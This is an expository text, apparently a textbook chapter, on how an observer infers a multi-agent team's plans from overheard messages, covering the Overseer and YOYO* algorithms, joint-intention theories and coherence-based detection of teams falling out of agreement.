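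Kaminka and colleagues used a different rule in *A Fly on the Wall* (2000) and in their 2001 paper. The observer put an agent in the waiting state only if every way out of its plan required a message. Otherwise, all the probability that left the plan went to the plans that could follow. With a single successor, a message probability of 0.9 had the same effect as zero, while a probability of exactly 1 kept the agent waiting indefinitely. The 2002 rule removes this jump.

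A third possibility is that agents send their messages instantly and the observer hears every one. Silence is then evidence that the plan is still running. The probability that the plan has not ended is 0.37, and the probability that it ended without a message is 0.06. By Bayes' rule, an observer who has heard nothing should therefore put the chance that the plan is still running at 85% and the chance that it has ended at 15%.

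The choice of rule matters more as the silence continues:

| Rule | Silent ticks | Still executing | Finished but waiting | On the next plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 rule | 60 | 37% | 57% | 6% |
| 2001 rule | 60 | 37% | 0% | 63% |
| Instant messages, all heard | 60 | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 2002 rule | 300 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 2001 rule | 300 | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Instant messages, all heard | 300 | 6% | 0% | 94% |

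After 300 ticks, an observer using the 2002 rule would conclude that the agent had probably got stuck between two plans. An observer that assumed messages were sent instantly would conclude that the agent had moved on without announcing it. The observer can't choose between these conclusions by listening for longer, because it needs to know whether agents sometimes wait before sending messages, how often messages get lost, and what an agent does when it fails.

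A long wait for a message can be informative. Kaminka and colleagues report that Overseer could detect when a particular message was late or missing, and that this revealed failures they had not originally considered. It used a simple record of which plans the agents had announced in the past, and whether they had announced the start or the end. A record from a single run substantially reduced the number of hypotheses Overseer had to consider in other runs. The record worked less well for messages that agents sent only in rare circumstances, including some failures.

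Silence is easiest to interpret when an agent always announces a change. For example, the program that looks up threats answers a query before each new route. If it always sends a message when it has finished, $m_{XY}$ is 1, and the observer can rule out that the program has moved to the next step until that message is heard. To conclude that the helicopters have not yet taken the new route, the observer also needs an assumption about how the team works together, which the next section examines.

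### Updating when an agent starts a plan

Overseer assumes that agents send truthful messages, since their teammates rely on those messages, and that they don't try to prevent the observer from listening. A later section drops both assumptions. If messages are truthful and an agent announces that it is starting $Y$, which appears only once in the hierarchy, the observer can set the probability of $Y$ to 1, whatever its previous value. It does the same for the larger plans that contain $Y$. If $Y$ begins with one of several smaller plans, the observer divides the probability equally among them.

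For example, Overseer begins a run by assigning probability 1 to a pilot processing orders. When the pilot announces the start of "fly-flight-plan", that probability falls to 0 and the probability of flying rises to 1. During the silence that follows, some of the probability of flying shifts at each tick to the landing-zone manoeuvres, unless the pilot always announces that change. The probability of "evacuate" remains at 1 throughout.

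A truthful message can still be ambiguous. The plan "land-troops" occurs twice in the evacuation: once when the helicopters pick up the civilians and again when they drop them off. A message that an agent is starting "land-troops" doesn't indicate which of the two it means. To decide between them, Overseer considers how likely it was that the agent was ready to start each one. For each occurrence of $Y$, it adds up the plans $X$ that can come immediately before:

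$$E_{t+1}(Y) \propto \sum_{X} W_t(X)\,p_{XY}\,m_{XY}.$$

Only the waiting probabilities appear here, because an agent can't start a new plan before it has finished the last one.

Suppose that before the message, the observer assigned a probability of 0.30 that the pilot had finished the flight to the civilians and 0.10 that the pilot had finished the flight to safety. If the transition and message probabilities are the same for both, the probability is now 0.75 that the pilot is picking people up and 0.25 that the pilot is dropping them off. The initial 0.30 and 0.10 depend largely on the estimated durations of earlier plans. If the outward flight took twice as long as usual, the observer may choose the wrong landing, even though it correctly heard a true message. A later message that names a plan occurring only once would correct the mistake.

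### Updating when an agent ends a plan

When an agent announces the end of $X$, the observer knows that $X$ is over but may not know what comes next. It gives each possible next plan $Y$ a probability according to

$$E_{t+1}(Y) \propto W_t(X)\,p_{XY}\,m_{XY}.$$

If $X$ occurs only once in the hierarchy, $W_t(X)$ is the same for every $Y$, so the result depends only on the transition probability and the message probability.

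The message probability can outweigh the transition probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stage of a flight ends nine times out of ten with the pilots reaching a waypoint and flying on, and otherwise with them seeing a tank and evading it. In line with STEAM's test, they announce a waypoint with probability 0.05 and a tank with probability 0.95.

| What the pilots do next | Transition probability | Message probability | Product | Probability after the message |
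|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly on | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 32% |
| Evade a tank | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 68% |

Evading a tank is the rarer event, but the message makes it the more likely explanation because pilots seldom announce anything else. If the stage ends and the pilots have moved on without sending a message, the probability that they are evading a tank is less than 1%.

This rule uses only the name of the plan that has ended. The pilot's message in Tambe's example also contained the reason and the tank's location, which would have removed the ambiguity. An observer that can interpret more of each message therefore has less need for these estimates. But "land-troops" would remain ambiguous unless the agents happened to include something that distinguished the two landings. Their teammates don't need that information, because they already know which landing they are on.

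### The cost of an update

Overseer must finish each update before the next tick. It processes each plan and each possible transition a fixed number of times, so the computation for one agent grows linearly with the size of the plan hierarchy. In the evacuation, each agent's hierarchy had 66 entries, counting a plan once for each place it occurred.

Kaminka and colleagues compare this with a general dynamic Bayesian network, the kind of model that Albrecht and colleagues used to predict players' actions in the adventure game. For a hierarchy with $M$ entries, they count about $4M + M^2$ yes-or-no variables, where the $M^2$ term allows for a possible message between every pair of plans. They estimate that exact inference requires computation on the order of $2^{M^2}$ at each tick. With 66 entries, there are 4,620 variables, and $2^{M^2}$ has more than 1,300 digits.

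That comparison exaggerates the advantage. Most plans in the hierarchy can lead to only a few others, so a network that left out the impossible transitions would be much smaller. Still, the comparison shows that an observer can't run the most general network during a mission.

Overseer saves most of its work by ignoring the past. It assumes that the chance of a message depends only on the plan the agent is leaving and the plan it is entering, and that the chance of a plan ending doesn't depend on how long it has run. For each update, it therefore needs no history beyond its current probabilities. But if the agents repeat a sequence of plans, Overseer can't count the repetitions, so it would treat the third flight in such a sequence exactly like the first, even if the third always took twice as long.

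The method also uses no messages from other agents when it estimates an agent's progress. When one pilot announces that the team is ending its flight, Overseer updates its estimate for that pilot and leaves the estimates for the other seven unchanged. If a pilot sends only two messages in a mission, nearly every estimate for that pilot therefore depends on the average durations of its plans.

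## Why is a team easier to follow than its members one by one?

Tracking each agent separately, as in the previous section, worked very badly. At dozens of points in each test run, Kaminka and colleagues compared Overseer's most probable account of the team with what the agents were doing. On average, the account was right less than 4% of the time.

The scoring may partly explain the low accuracy of tracking each agent separately. Overseer predicted the team's state by combining the most probable state of each agent. If a prediction counted as right only when the states of all 11 agents were correct, trackers that were each right 75% of the time would have scored only about 4%, assuming independent errors. But Kaminka and colleagues mainly blame the shortage of messages. Between messages, each tracker could use only average durations, and actual durations varied widely.

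Using knowledge about the team raised the average to 84% without any extra overheard messages. This knowledge covered which members do which job, which plans they carry out together, and when at least one of them will send a message.

### Roles

When the helicopters reach the landing zone, the transports begin "transport operations" and the escorts begin "escort operations". Suppose a tracker assigns a 0.8 probability to a pilot having reached this point. Without information about the pilot's job, it has to split this equally, 0.4 to each plan. If its data include the fact that the pilot flies a transport, it can assign the whole 0.8 to transport operations.

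Overseer gets this knowledge from the team hierarchy, the tree that shows which agents and subteams belong to which team. Overseer assumes that no pilot picks a plan meant for another role. Roles narrow down what an agent could be doing at a given stage, but they don't help the observer work out which stage the agent has reached.

### Coherence

Coherence is agreement among team members on which team plan they are carrying out, and the STEAM rules exist to maintain it. A transport pilot announces the start of transport operations to get the other transports to start too, so an observer can treat the message as evidence about everyone who receives it. Kaminka and colleagues replaced the assumption that the agents were independent with the assumption that they coordinated successfully.

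This leaves far fewer hypotheses. If each of 11 agents could be carrying out any of 40 plans, there are $40^{11}$ combinations, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$. In at most 40 of them do all the agents have the same plan. More generally, if the evidence so far leaves agent $i$ with $k_i$ possible plans, the number of combinations is

$$k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_N,$$

but the number of coherent ones is at most the smallest $k_i$. Suppose a message narrows one agent down to two plans while the other ten could still be doing anything. About $2 \times 10^{16}$ combinations remain, of which only two are coherent. The observer has learned almost as much about the ten silent agents as about the one that sent the message.

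This count assumes that all the agents share one plan. When the transports and escorts work separately, the two subteams can be at different steps, so five steps each would give 25 coherent combinations. The observer doesn't have to list them, because it can keep one set of probabilities for each subteam.

Coherence is an assumption about the team, so relying on it can also spread mistakes. If an observer that assumes coherence confuses the two landings called "land-troops", it is wrong about every pilot in the subteam, while a tracker that follows a single pilot would be wrong only about that pilot.

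Tambe had already used coherence in 1996 to track teams from their visible actions. He assumed that the observer would see something whenever an agent changed state. Overseer picked up only occasional messages, so it also needed a way to interpret long silences.

### When the whole team is silent

An observer can rule out a step if it knows that a particular agent always announces it and hasn't heard the announcement. Often, though, nobody can predict which agent will send the message. For example, several helicopters may be heading for the stranded civilians, and the first to arrive will report the civilians' location. The observer knows only that one of the helicopters will send a report.

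Suppose eight pilots are equally likely to arrive first, and only the first to arrive sends a message. Each pilot has a 1/8 chance of sending it, but the chance that someone on the team sends it is 1. If the flight lasts 60 ticks on average and the observer has heard nothing for 60 ticks, a tracker that follows one pilot gives about a 55% chance that the pilot has moved on to the next plan. An observer that knows the first pilot to arrive always sends a message gives a chance of zero.

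Overseer therefore redefines the message probability $m_{XY}$ as the chance that at least one member sends a message when the team goes from $X$ to $Y$. Overseer can estimate this from its record of past announcements, without reproducing the agents' own calculation.

Goldman and colleagues' observer treated a missing step as evidence against a goal. When a predicted message has not arrived, Overseer infers only that the team has not yet reached the corresponding step, and continues to predict the message.

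### One message in the YOYO* algorithm

Overseer could apply coherence by keeping a separate tracker for each agent and linking the trackers. Eleven agents form 55 pairs, and each pair would need a link for every plan its members share. With 40 shared plans, that makes 2,200 links, and Overseer would have to take all of them into account whenever a probability changed.

Kaminka and colleagues' algorithm, YOYO*, avoids this by leaving out every hypothesis in which members of the same team disagree. It keeps a single plan hierarchy for everyone. Each entry is labeled with a team or subteam, and its probability is the probability that all members of that team are carrying out the plan.

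As probabilities spread through the hierarchy, a tracker for one agent has to split the probability of the landing-zone manoeuvres between transport and escort operations, because one pilot can't do both. YOYO* copies the full probability to each operation, because two subteams carry them out at the same time.

Suppose the team has been flying for a while, and the observer is unsure whether it has arrived. Then one transport pilot announces the start of transport operations. With invented numbers, the probabilities change as follows:

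| Plan | Carried out by | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly-flight-plan | Transports and escorts | 0.60 | 0 |
| Landing-zone manoeuvres | Transports and escorts | 0.40 | 1 |
| Transport operations | Transports | 0.40 | 1 |
| Escort operations | Escorts | 0.40 | 1 |
| Escort operations, step 1 | Escorts | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Escort operations, step 2 | Escorts | 0.10 | 0.25 |

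YOYO* gets from one column to the other in five steps:

1. It looks up the sender in the team hierarchy, finds that it belongs to the transports, and considers only plans that the transports are allowed to start.
2. It raises the probability of transport operations to 1.
3. It moves up to the plan that contains transport operations, the landing-zone manoeuvres, and raises that to 1 as well.
4. The transports carry out this larger plan together with the escorts, so YOYO* moves down the escorts' branch and adjusts the probabilities there.
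5. It moves up again to "execute mission" and then to "evacuate", and would adjust other subteams in the same way. Here both plans already had a probability of 1, so nothing changes.

In step 4, YOYO* adjusts each plan $Y$ on the escorts' branch in proportion to the plan $P$ that contains it:

$$E_{t+1}(Y) = \frac{E_t(Y)}{E_t(P)}\,E_{t+1}(P).$$

Step 1 of escort operations has three quarters of its parent plan's probability both before and after the message. The observer learns that the escorts are at the landing zone, but it gets no new evidence about how far their operations there have progressed.

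The probability of flying falls to 0 because a team can't be flying and landing at once. With separate trackers, every other helicopter would have stayed at 0.60 and 0.40. YOYO* is named for moving up and down the hierarchy.

### The cost of tracking a team

Let $M$ be the number of entries in the plan hierarchy and $N$ the number of agents. Leaving out constant factors, the work at each tick grows as follows:

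| What the observer hears | Separate trackers | Separate trackers linked by coherence | YOYO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $MN$ | At least $MN^2$ | $M$ |
| One message | $MN$ | At least $MN^2$ | $M + N$ |
| Messages from all agents about different plans | $MN$ | At least $MN^2$ | $M^2 + MN$ |

The last row is YOYO*'s worst case, and it never occurred in the evacuation. Agents sometimes sent messages at the same time, but these messages nearly always concerned the same plan, so YOYO* could handle them as a single update. Three agents announced different plans at the same moment only about once per run of about 900 ticks.

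YOYO* also uses less memory than separate trackers. For 11 agents, Kaminka and colleagues report that it needs 66 plan entries instead of 726, about 91% fewer. Each additional agent would add 66 entries to the separate trackers but only one to YOYO*, in the team hierarchy. The reduction depends on how many plans the agents share. If they shared none, YOYO* would need as many plan entries as the separate trackers.

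### How accurate was Overseer?

Kaminka and colleagues tested Overseer on ten runs of the evacuation, labelled A to J. Each lasted 10 to 20 minutes and provided between 22 and 45 comparisons. They tried the techniques separately and together:

| Techniques | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate trackers with average durations | Under 4% on average |
| Coherence, choosing at random among the remaining hypotheses | 15 to 30 percentage points higher |
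| Coherence and average durations | Much better than coherence alone |
| Coherence and message predictions, choosing at random among the remaining hypotheses | Better still in almost every run |
| Coherence, average durations and message predictions | 84% on average, and the best result in every run |

With all the techniques combined, accuracy ranged from 72% in run E to 97% in run I.

Message predictions usually helped Overseer more than estimates of how long plans last, even though it then had to choose at random among the remaining hypotheses. The predictions often left only one or two, and a random choice between two is right half the time. Without the predictions, there were often 10 to 20 hypotheses, and the rough duration estimates were not good enough to pick out the right one.

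In runs B and J, durations helped more than message predictions. Agents crashed or stopped responding more often in these runs than in most others. Overseer had learned its predictions from successful runs, in which the agents had no failures to report. In run J, the agents sent messages about the failures instead of their usual ones. The predictions then ruled out few hypotheses, so Overseer was again guessing among many.

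An operator most needs to know what a team is doing when something has gone wrong, which is when predictions learned from successful runs are least reliable. Including failed runs in the training records should help if the same failures happen again, but it won't prepare the observer for new ones. Failures don't explain all of the results, because the predictions worked normally in some other runs with failures, and in run C durations worked unusually well although nothing had failed.

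The combination was still the best choice in runs B and J. The model of durations and the message predictions tend to fail for different reasons. A slow network makes plans last longer without changing which messages the agents send, while a crash changes the messages. Kaminka and colleagues conclude that several inaccurate techniques that need little computation can work better together than one carefully refined technique. Their results support this for the techniques they tried, but they did not build a more accurate model of durations for comparison.

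All ten runs came from one application, with the same plan hierarchy and the same kind of mission, and the team completed its task in every run. The 84% therefore estimates how well Overseer follows this team when the team eventually succeeds. Kaminka and colleagues also had partial versions of YOYO* for simulated robot football and a battlefield simulation, but report only the memory it would save there.

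#### Losing one message in ten

An observer that relies on expected messages could go on waiting for one that it has missed.

To test this, Kaminka and colleagues hid a random 10% of the messages from Overseer in runs E, I and J, three times for each run. The agents still received every message, so the team's behavior did not change. The researchers also lowered the probability of each expected message from 1 to 0.9. Accuracy hardly changed in run E, fell by less than 8% in run I, and fell by slightly more than 10% in run J.

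Coherence probably helped here too, because several agents often announce the same plan and Overseer needs to hear only one announcement. If three pilots send the same announcement and each message independently has a 10% chance of getting lost, the chance of missing all three is 1 in 1,000.

However, the test was easier than many real situations. The researchers told Overseer how often messages would go missing, and the losses were independent. If a broken connection hid every message from the transports for five minutes, all the copies would be lost.

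#### Comparison with people

Kaminka and colleagues also gave the messages from runs E, I and J to five people. All five had some general knowledge of hierarchical control structures, but none had monitored a team this way or was familiar with the evacuation. They received the messages in printed books, along with the plan hierarchy, the team hierarchy and the average durations. After each message, they read how much time had passed and wrote down what they thought every agent was now doing. They had unlimited time but could not look ahead or change earlier answers. A vague answer, such as "somewhere in the flight plan", counted as wrong.

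These novices were right about 60% of the time on average, and averaged no more than 70% in their best run. Overseer did considerably better, but part of the gap may come from what it knew about the team rather than how well it reasoned. One of its most useful sources of information was a record of which plans the agents usually announced, and Kaminka and colleagues do not mention giving the novices any such record.

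The comparison also included one expert, Kaminka, the paper's first author, who did better than Overseer in run E and worse in runs I and J. He had as much experience with the evacuation as anyone could have and already knew these three runs. This should have helped him, which makes Overseer's results in runs I and J more impressive. But results from one person who helped design the system can't show how experts in general would perform. Kaminka and colleagues explain that training another expert would have taken too long.

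The expert's accuracy was fairly constant across the three runs, while Overseer and the novices did well on the same runs and badly on the same runs. In run E, the expert may have noticed evidence in the messages that Overseer did not use, or he may have remembered what happened.

### What YOYO* cannot represent

YOYO* cannot represent some members of a team having moved on to the next team plan while others have not. In Tambe's simulation, a commander left its company behind. If it had announced the flight home as a plan for everyone, YOYO* would have inferred that every helicopter was on its way. Separate trackers could have represented what actually happened, although with so few messages they might not have given it a high probability.

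Lost and delayed messages can cause the same problem. If the message to start a plan reaches some members a few seconds before the others, the team is briefly in a state that YOYO* cannot represent.

Agents can still work on different things at the same time. Two pilots with separate tasks within one shared plan can each proceed at their own pace. YOYO* can also follow subteams on separate plans, as it does with the transports and escorts, provided the designer has listed the subteams and their plans. The designer therefore has to anticipate every legitimate way the team might split up. A later section examines the errors caused by a wrong list of members.

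Kaminka and colleagues think this limitation is worth accepting because coherence made Overseer much more accurate. But since the team completed its task in all ten runs, the evaluation provides little evidence of how much the limitation would matter if a team's members stopped working together. YOYO* can still help detect many disagreements, as the next section explains.

### Later research on overhearing

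Overseer could rely on a shared plan hierarchy because one group had assembled the team. In an open system, agents from different designers interact without a shared hierarchy, and the observer may know nothing about how they work internally. But the agents often follow standard rules for conversations. In one such protocol, a manager invites bids for a job, contractors reply, and the manager accepts one bid.

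Gutnik and Kaminka's *Towards a Formal Approach to Overhearing* starts to develop a formal model for this setting, with algorithms for identifying which conversation the agents are having. Overseer did not need to identify the conversation, because each message named its plan. The agents in Gutnik and Kaminka's model know that somebody is overhearing them, but this is still keyhole recognition if they behave exactly as they would otherwise.

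Once the observer has identified the conversation, it has to keep track of it. Gutnik and Kaminka (2006), in *Representing Conversations for Scalable Overhearing*, do this with Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram made of places and of transitions that connect them, with tokens to mark the current state. To follow the bidding, the observer would proceed like this:

1. After the manager invites bids, a token sits in the place for "waiting for bids".
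2. When the observer overhears a bid, it puts another token in the place for that message.
3. With both tokens present, the transition between those places and "bid received" can fire. It removes the two tokens and puts one in "bid received".

If the observer overhears a bid when nobody has invited any, the transition can't fire, and the observer has reason to suspect a fault.

The observer can record the state of each participant separately or the state of the conversation as a whole. With one sender and one receiver, separate records give four possible states for each message, because the sender may or may not have sent it and the receiver may or may not believe it has arrived. If the network guarantees delivery, the observer usually needs only two states, before the message and after it, however many agents receive it. As with YOYO*, the smaller representation leaves out the cases in which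 the participants disagree, which an observer must keep if it needs to follow messages in transit.

Gutnik and Kaminka also use a single net for all conversations of the same type. Each token carries a label, called a colour, that identifies the conversation it belongs to. For $K$ possible messages, $R$ roles and $C$ conversations, the memory needed grows as

$$K + C\log C,$$

whereas a separate net for every conversation, with separate states for every participant, needs memory that grows as $KRC$. With 10 possible messages, 3 roles and 1,000 conversations, $KRC$ is 30,000. The single net needs on the order of 10 places, plus 1,000 tokens with labels of about 10 bits each. The time needed is the same either way, because the observer has to process every message it overhears.

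In a large organisation, the observer may not be able to listen to everyone. Gutnik and Kaminka (2006), in *Experiments in Selective Overhearing of Hierarchical Organizations*, simulated conversations in such organisations and compared strategies for choosing which agents to overhear. In teams like the evacuation's, coherence suggests that a second listener is more useful among the escorts if a message from any one transport reveals what all the transports are doing. A single observer may also have trouble covering agents that are far apart, so Gutnik and Kaminka (2006), in *From Centralized to Distributed Selective Overhearing*, studied teams of observers and what happens when they choose their targets without central coordination.

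More recently, researchers have also applied the term "overhearing" to programs that listen to people. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, describes systems built on large language models that follow a conversation between people without taking part in it, and offer suggestions or carry out background tasks. People in conversation rarely have a written plan hierarchy or a fixed rule for when to speak, so Overseer's methods would not transfer directly to these systems.

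## How can an observer tell whether agents are following the same plan?

Overseer was accurate largely because it assumed that team members agree on their current plan, and YOYO* could not even represent a team in which some members had moved on without the rest. To notice such a split, an observer has to check for agreement instead of assuming it. That means keeping three questions apart:

| Question | Evidence the observer needs |
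|---|---|
| Which plan in the library is this agent following? | The agent's actions or messages, and a library to match them against |
| Are these two agents following the same plan now? | Behaviour that would look different if their plans differed |
| Do these two agents have the same library of plans? | The libraries themselves, or the agents' behaviour in many situations |

An observer can tell that two agents are following different plans without knowing what either plan is. For example, if two colleagues leave their office and turn in opposite directions, an observer can see that they are not walking somewhere together, even though she has no idea where either is going.

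An observer who infers two colleagues' plans separately can be sure whether the plans match only if she is certain of both. Suppose each colleague, independently, has a 60% chance of going to the station and a 40% chance of going to the gym. Her best guess for both is the station, but the chance that they are going to the same place is only 52%.

The third question is what the colleagues know how to do. They may walk to the station together every evening even though one knows only one route and the other knows five. The observer won't see this difference until roadworks close their usual street. People with identical plan libraries can also follow different plans if one has noticed something the other has missed.

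### What it means to share a plan

Two people can follow the same plan without sharing it. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) point out that ordinary traffic is not teamwork, even though the drivers act at the same time and the rules of the road coordinate them. Driving in a convoy, however, is teamwork. Cohen and Levesque argue that people act jointly when they share certain mental properties, which their theory of joint intentions specifies.

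An earlier paper, *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), explains why individual intentions are not enough for joint action. In its example, driver A leads driver B towards B's home until B knows the way. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. But if A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, nothing in this arrangement stops him from speeding off. The drivers can also misread each other. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on without him.

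Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint commitment to a goal by three conditions:

1. The agents mutually believe that they have not yet achieved the goal.
2. They mutually believe that they both want to achieve it.
3. They mutually believe that each of them either still wants to achieve it or, having privately found that it is achieved or impossible, wants to make this known to the other. This lasts until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, that it is impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it has gone.

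Mutual belief means that each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Agents have a joint intention when they are jointly committed to carrying out an action while mutually believing that they are doing so.

Under the third condition, A can't just drive off if he discovers that he is lost, but has to tell B. STEAM's rule that no member may silently drop a team plan has the same purpose. If a driver turns off without signalling, an observer therefore has some reason to doubt that the two are still a convoy.

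Levesque and colleagues assume that the agents can always reach mutual belief eventually. If driver A's indicator is broken, A may be committed but look exactly like a driver who has given up. Their definition also requires trust, so if B secretly doubts that A shares the goal, there is no joint commitment, even if A thinks there is. They acknowledge that their theory defines commitment but gives no criteria for recognising a true one.

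Joint intentions theory focuses on agreement about a goal. SharedPlans, a theory that Barbara Grosz first developed with Candace Sidner, also requires agreement about how to achieve it. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, revised the theory. In their version, a group with a collaborative plan has:

- mutual belief in a recipe for the action, which may be incomplete;
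- individual intentions that the group should succeed, and that each member should succeed in his or her part;
- individual or joint plans for the parts.

In the main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner together. She makes the appetiser, he makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Neither needs to know every detail of the other's dish, but they must not both need the same pan at the same time. An observer has to compare their plans for the dinner as a whole, because if she compared only their individual actions, she would wrongly conclude that they disagree.

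Kate and Dan don't need the same library either. One may know a recipe the other doesn't, and Grosz and Kraus expect collaborators to combine what they know.

### The missed waypoint

Both theories define sharing in terms of beliefs and intentions, which an observer can't see. In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, Kaminka and Tambe (2000) test a narrower condition. They assume the agents are a team and check whether all the members are executing the same team plan.

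Researchers had collected dozens of failures in simulated attack helicopters and in a simulated football team. Preliminary figures suggested that in at least 30% of the reported failures, the agents' relationships had broken down, for example because they no longer agreed on a plan. None of the agents noticed, because each took its teammates' silence as a sign that they were still coordinated. People watching the simulations usually noticed quickly. Constant radio contact between the helicopters was impractical because they were in hostile territory, it would have taken too many messages, and in some cases the radio had failed.

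In one failure, a scout and two attackers were flying to a waypoint. The attackers should have landed there while the scout went ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensors failed to detect the waypoint, so it kept flying behind the scout while the other attacker landed.

Three team plans matter here:

- In the flight plan (F), all three helicopters fly in formation.
- In the waiting plan (W), the attackers land and the scout flies ahead.
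- In the halt plan (H), headquarters has ordered everyone to land.

Kaminka and Tambe's program first lists the plans that fit each helicopter's behaviour. Suppose all three have reached the waypoint and switched to W. The scout is flying, which fits F or W. Each attacker is on the ground, which fits W or H. An outside observer therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hypotheses about the team. An attacker observing the team knows its own plan, so it has only four.

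The program then ranks these hypotheses by their coherence level:

$$\text{coherence level} = \frac{\text{number of agents}}{\text{number of different plans}}$$

| Hypothesis (attacker, attacker, scout) | Different plans | Coherence level |
|---|---|---|
| W, W, W | 1 | 3 |
| W, H, W | 2 | 3/2 |
| W, H, F | 3 | 1 |

It chooses the most coherent hypothesis, or picks one at random if several are tied, and reports a failure if the chosen hypothesis contains more than one plan. It compares the agents' plans one level of the hierarchy at a time, starting at the top. All three helicopters are executing the mission, so it moves down to F, W and H. The comparison stops there because each pilot chooses its own actions below that level. The difference between the scout flying and the attackers waiting on the ground therefore doesn't count as a disagreement by itself.

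Kaminka and Tambe prefer coherent hypotheses, in which team members follow the same plan, because members try to stay together and so should agree more often than they disagree. Like Kautz's preference for the fewest plans, this rule can pick a hypothesis that is simple but false.

### Eight cases seen by one attacker

Each of the three helicopters can detect or miss the waypoint, which gives eight cases. Kaminka and Tambe worked out what one attacker would conclude in each, first with the most coherent hypothesis and then with the least coherent one. The plans in this table belong to the observing attacker, the other attacker and the scout, in that order:

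| Case | True plans | Most coherent hypothesis | Least coherent hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W, W, W | W, W, W: correctly no alarm | W, H, F: false alarm |
| 2 | F, W, W | F, W, F: detected | F, H, W: detected |
| 3 | W, F, W | W, F, W: detected | W, F, F: detected |
| 4 | F, F, W | F, F, F: missed | F, F, W: detected |
| 5 | W, W, F | W, W, W: missed | W, H, F: detected |
| 6 | F, W, F | F, W, F: detected | F, H, W: detected |
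| 7 | W, F, F | W, F, F: detected | W, F, F: detected |
| 8 | F, F, F | F, F, F: correctly no alarm | F, F, W: false alarm |

When the attacker chooses the most coherent hypothesis, it misses two of the six disagreements and raises no false alarms. In both missed cases, the attackers agree with each other but not with the scout. The scout keeps flying whether or not it has detected the waypoint, so case 5 looks exactly like case 1 to the attacker, and case 4 looks exactly like case 8.

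With the least coherent hypothesis, it misses nothing but raises two false alarms. It raises an alarm in all eight cases, so the alarm carries no information in this example.

The attacker can do better by keeping both hypotheses. If they lead to the same conclusion about whether there is a disagreement, that conclusion is correct. If their conclusions differ, the attacker has to check, for instance by radio. Here they differ in cases 1, 4, 5 and 8, so Kaminka and Tambe count four cases to verify instead of eight.

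In practice, the saving would probably be much smaller, because the cases are not equally likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each helicopter independently misses the waypoint 5% of the time. The two attackers then have the same plan on 90.5% of missions, and the observing attacker has to check every time. About 95% of these checks would find nothing wrong.

### What the observer can guarantee

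Detection is sound if every failure the observer reports is real, and complete if the observer reports every real failure. The helicopter results suggest that the most coherent hypothesis gives sound detection and the least coherent gives complete detection. Kaminka and Tambe prove that both results hold in general, under two conditions.

The first is that the team is simple, which means that its subteams have no separate team plans. The second is that the observer never rules out the truth. Let $M_A(B,P)$ be the set of plans that, to observer $A$, fit the behaviour of agent $B$ while $B$ is following plan $P$. For every team member $B$ and every plan $P$ that it might follow, the observer needs

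$$P \in M_A(B,P).$$

The set may also contain wrong plans, so the observer doesn't have to recognise any agent's plan correctly. But the guarantees no longer hold if the observer's library lacks the true plan, a problem covered in the next section.

By Theorem 1, an observer that chooses a most coherent hypothesis has sound detection under these conditions. If all the agents are following the same plan, the true hypothesis contains one plan and has the highest possible coherence level. Any hypothesis the observer chooses must have the same level, so it also assigns a single plan to all the agents, and the observer raises no alarm.

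By Theorem 2, an observer that chooses a least coherent hypothesis has complete detection under the same conditions. If two agents are following different plans, the true hypothesis contains at least two plans. The observer chooses a hypothesis with at least as many, so it raises an alarm.

Theorem 3 rules out having both. No deterministic rule that chooses between hypotheses by coherence alone can be sound and complete for every team. To see why, suppose agent $A$ is following plan $P_1$ and watches agent $B$, which behaves in the same way under $P_1$ and $P_2$. Whichever plan $B$ is following, $A$ has the same two hypotheses:

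$$(P_1, P_1) \quad\text{and}\quad (P_1, P_2).$$

If $B$ is following $P_1$, the rule must select the first hypothesis to avoid a false alarm. If $B$ is following $P_2$, it must select the second to avoid a miss. But a deterministic rule always makes the same selection from the same hypotheses, so it must be wrong in one of the two situations.

The observer needs evidence that differs between the two situations, such as a message from $B$ or another observer's report. Without it, a random choice would be right only by luck, and a better way of ranking the hypotheses would not help if it used the same observations.

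### Agents that monitor one another

The attacker misses cases 4 and 5 because it can't tell which plan the scout is following. The scout knows its own plan, so it can detect both. In case 4, the scout is following W and sees both attackers flying when they should have landed. In case 5, it is following F and sees them on the ground when they should be flying. If all three helicopters monitor one another and choose the most coherent hypothesis, at least one of them detects every disagreement, and none raises a false alarm.

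Kaminka and Tambe identify when this works in general. An agent $B$ is a key agent for plans $P_1$ and $P_2$ if every other agent $A$ can tell from $B$'s behaviour which of the two it is following:

$$M_A(B,P_1) \cap M_A(B,P_2) = \varnothing.$$

The helicopters also have a fourth team plan, J, in which the attackers fly out to join the scout. With this plan included, each role behaves as follows:

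| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Flight (F) | Fly | Flies |
| Wait at the waypoint (W) | Land | Flies |
| Halt (H) | Land | Lands |
| Join the scout (J) | Fly | Lands or hovers |

Neither column alone distinguishes all four plans, but any two rows differ in at least one column. Every pair of plans therefore has a key agent. Kaminka and Tambe call such a set of plans observably partitioned.

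Theorem 4 is that detection is both sound and complete if the team is simple, its plans are observably partitioned, and every member monitors the key agents, never rules out their true plans, and chooses a most coherent hypothesis. Soundness follows from Theorem 1. For completeness, suppose two members are following different plans, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and let $K$ be the key agent for that pair:

1. If $K$ is following $P_1$, any member following $P_2$ can see that $K$'s behaviour does not fit $P_2$.
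2. If $K$ is following $P_2$, any member following $P_1$ can see that $K$'s behaviour does not fit $P_1$.
3. If $K$ is following some third plan, its behaviour can't fit both $P_1$ and $P_2$, because $K$ behaves differently in those two. So the members following at least one of them will notice.

The method takes little computation, because each member keeps only one hypothesis and has to watch only the key agents. Watching one attacker and the scout is enough to tell the four helicopter plans apart, so nobody has to watch the second attacker. If the second attacker misses the waypoint and flies on, it will see the first attacker on the ground and detect the disagreement itself, but it will not know from this which of them is right.

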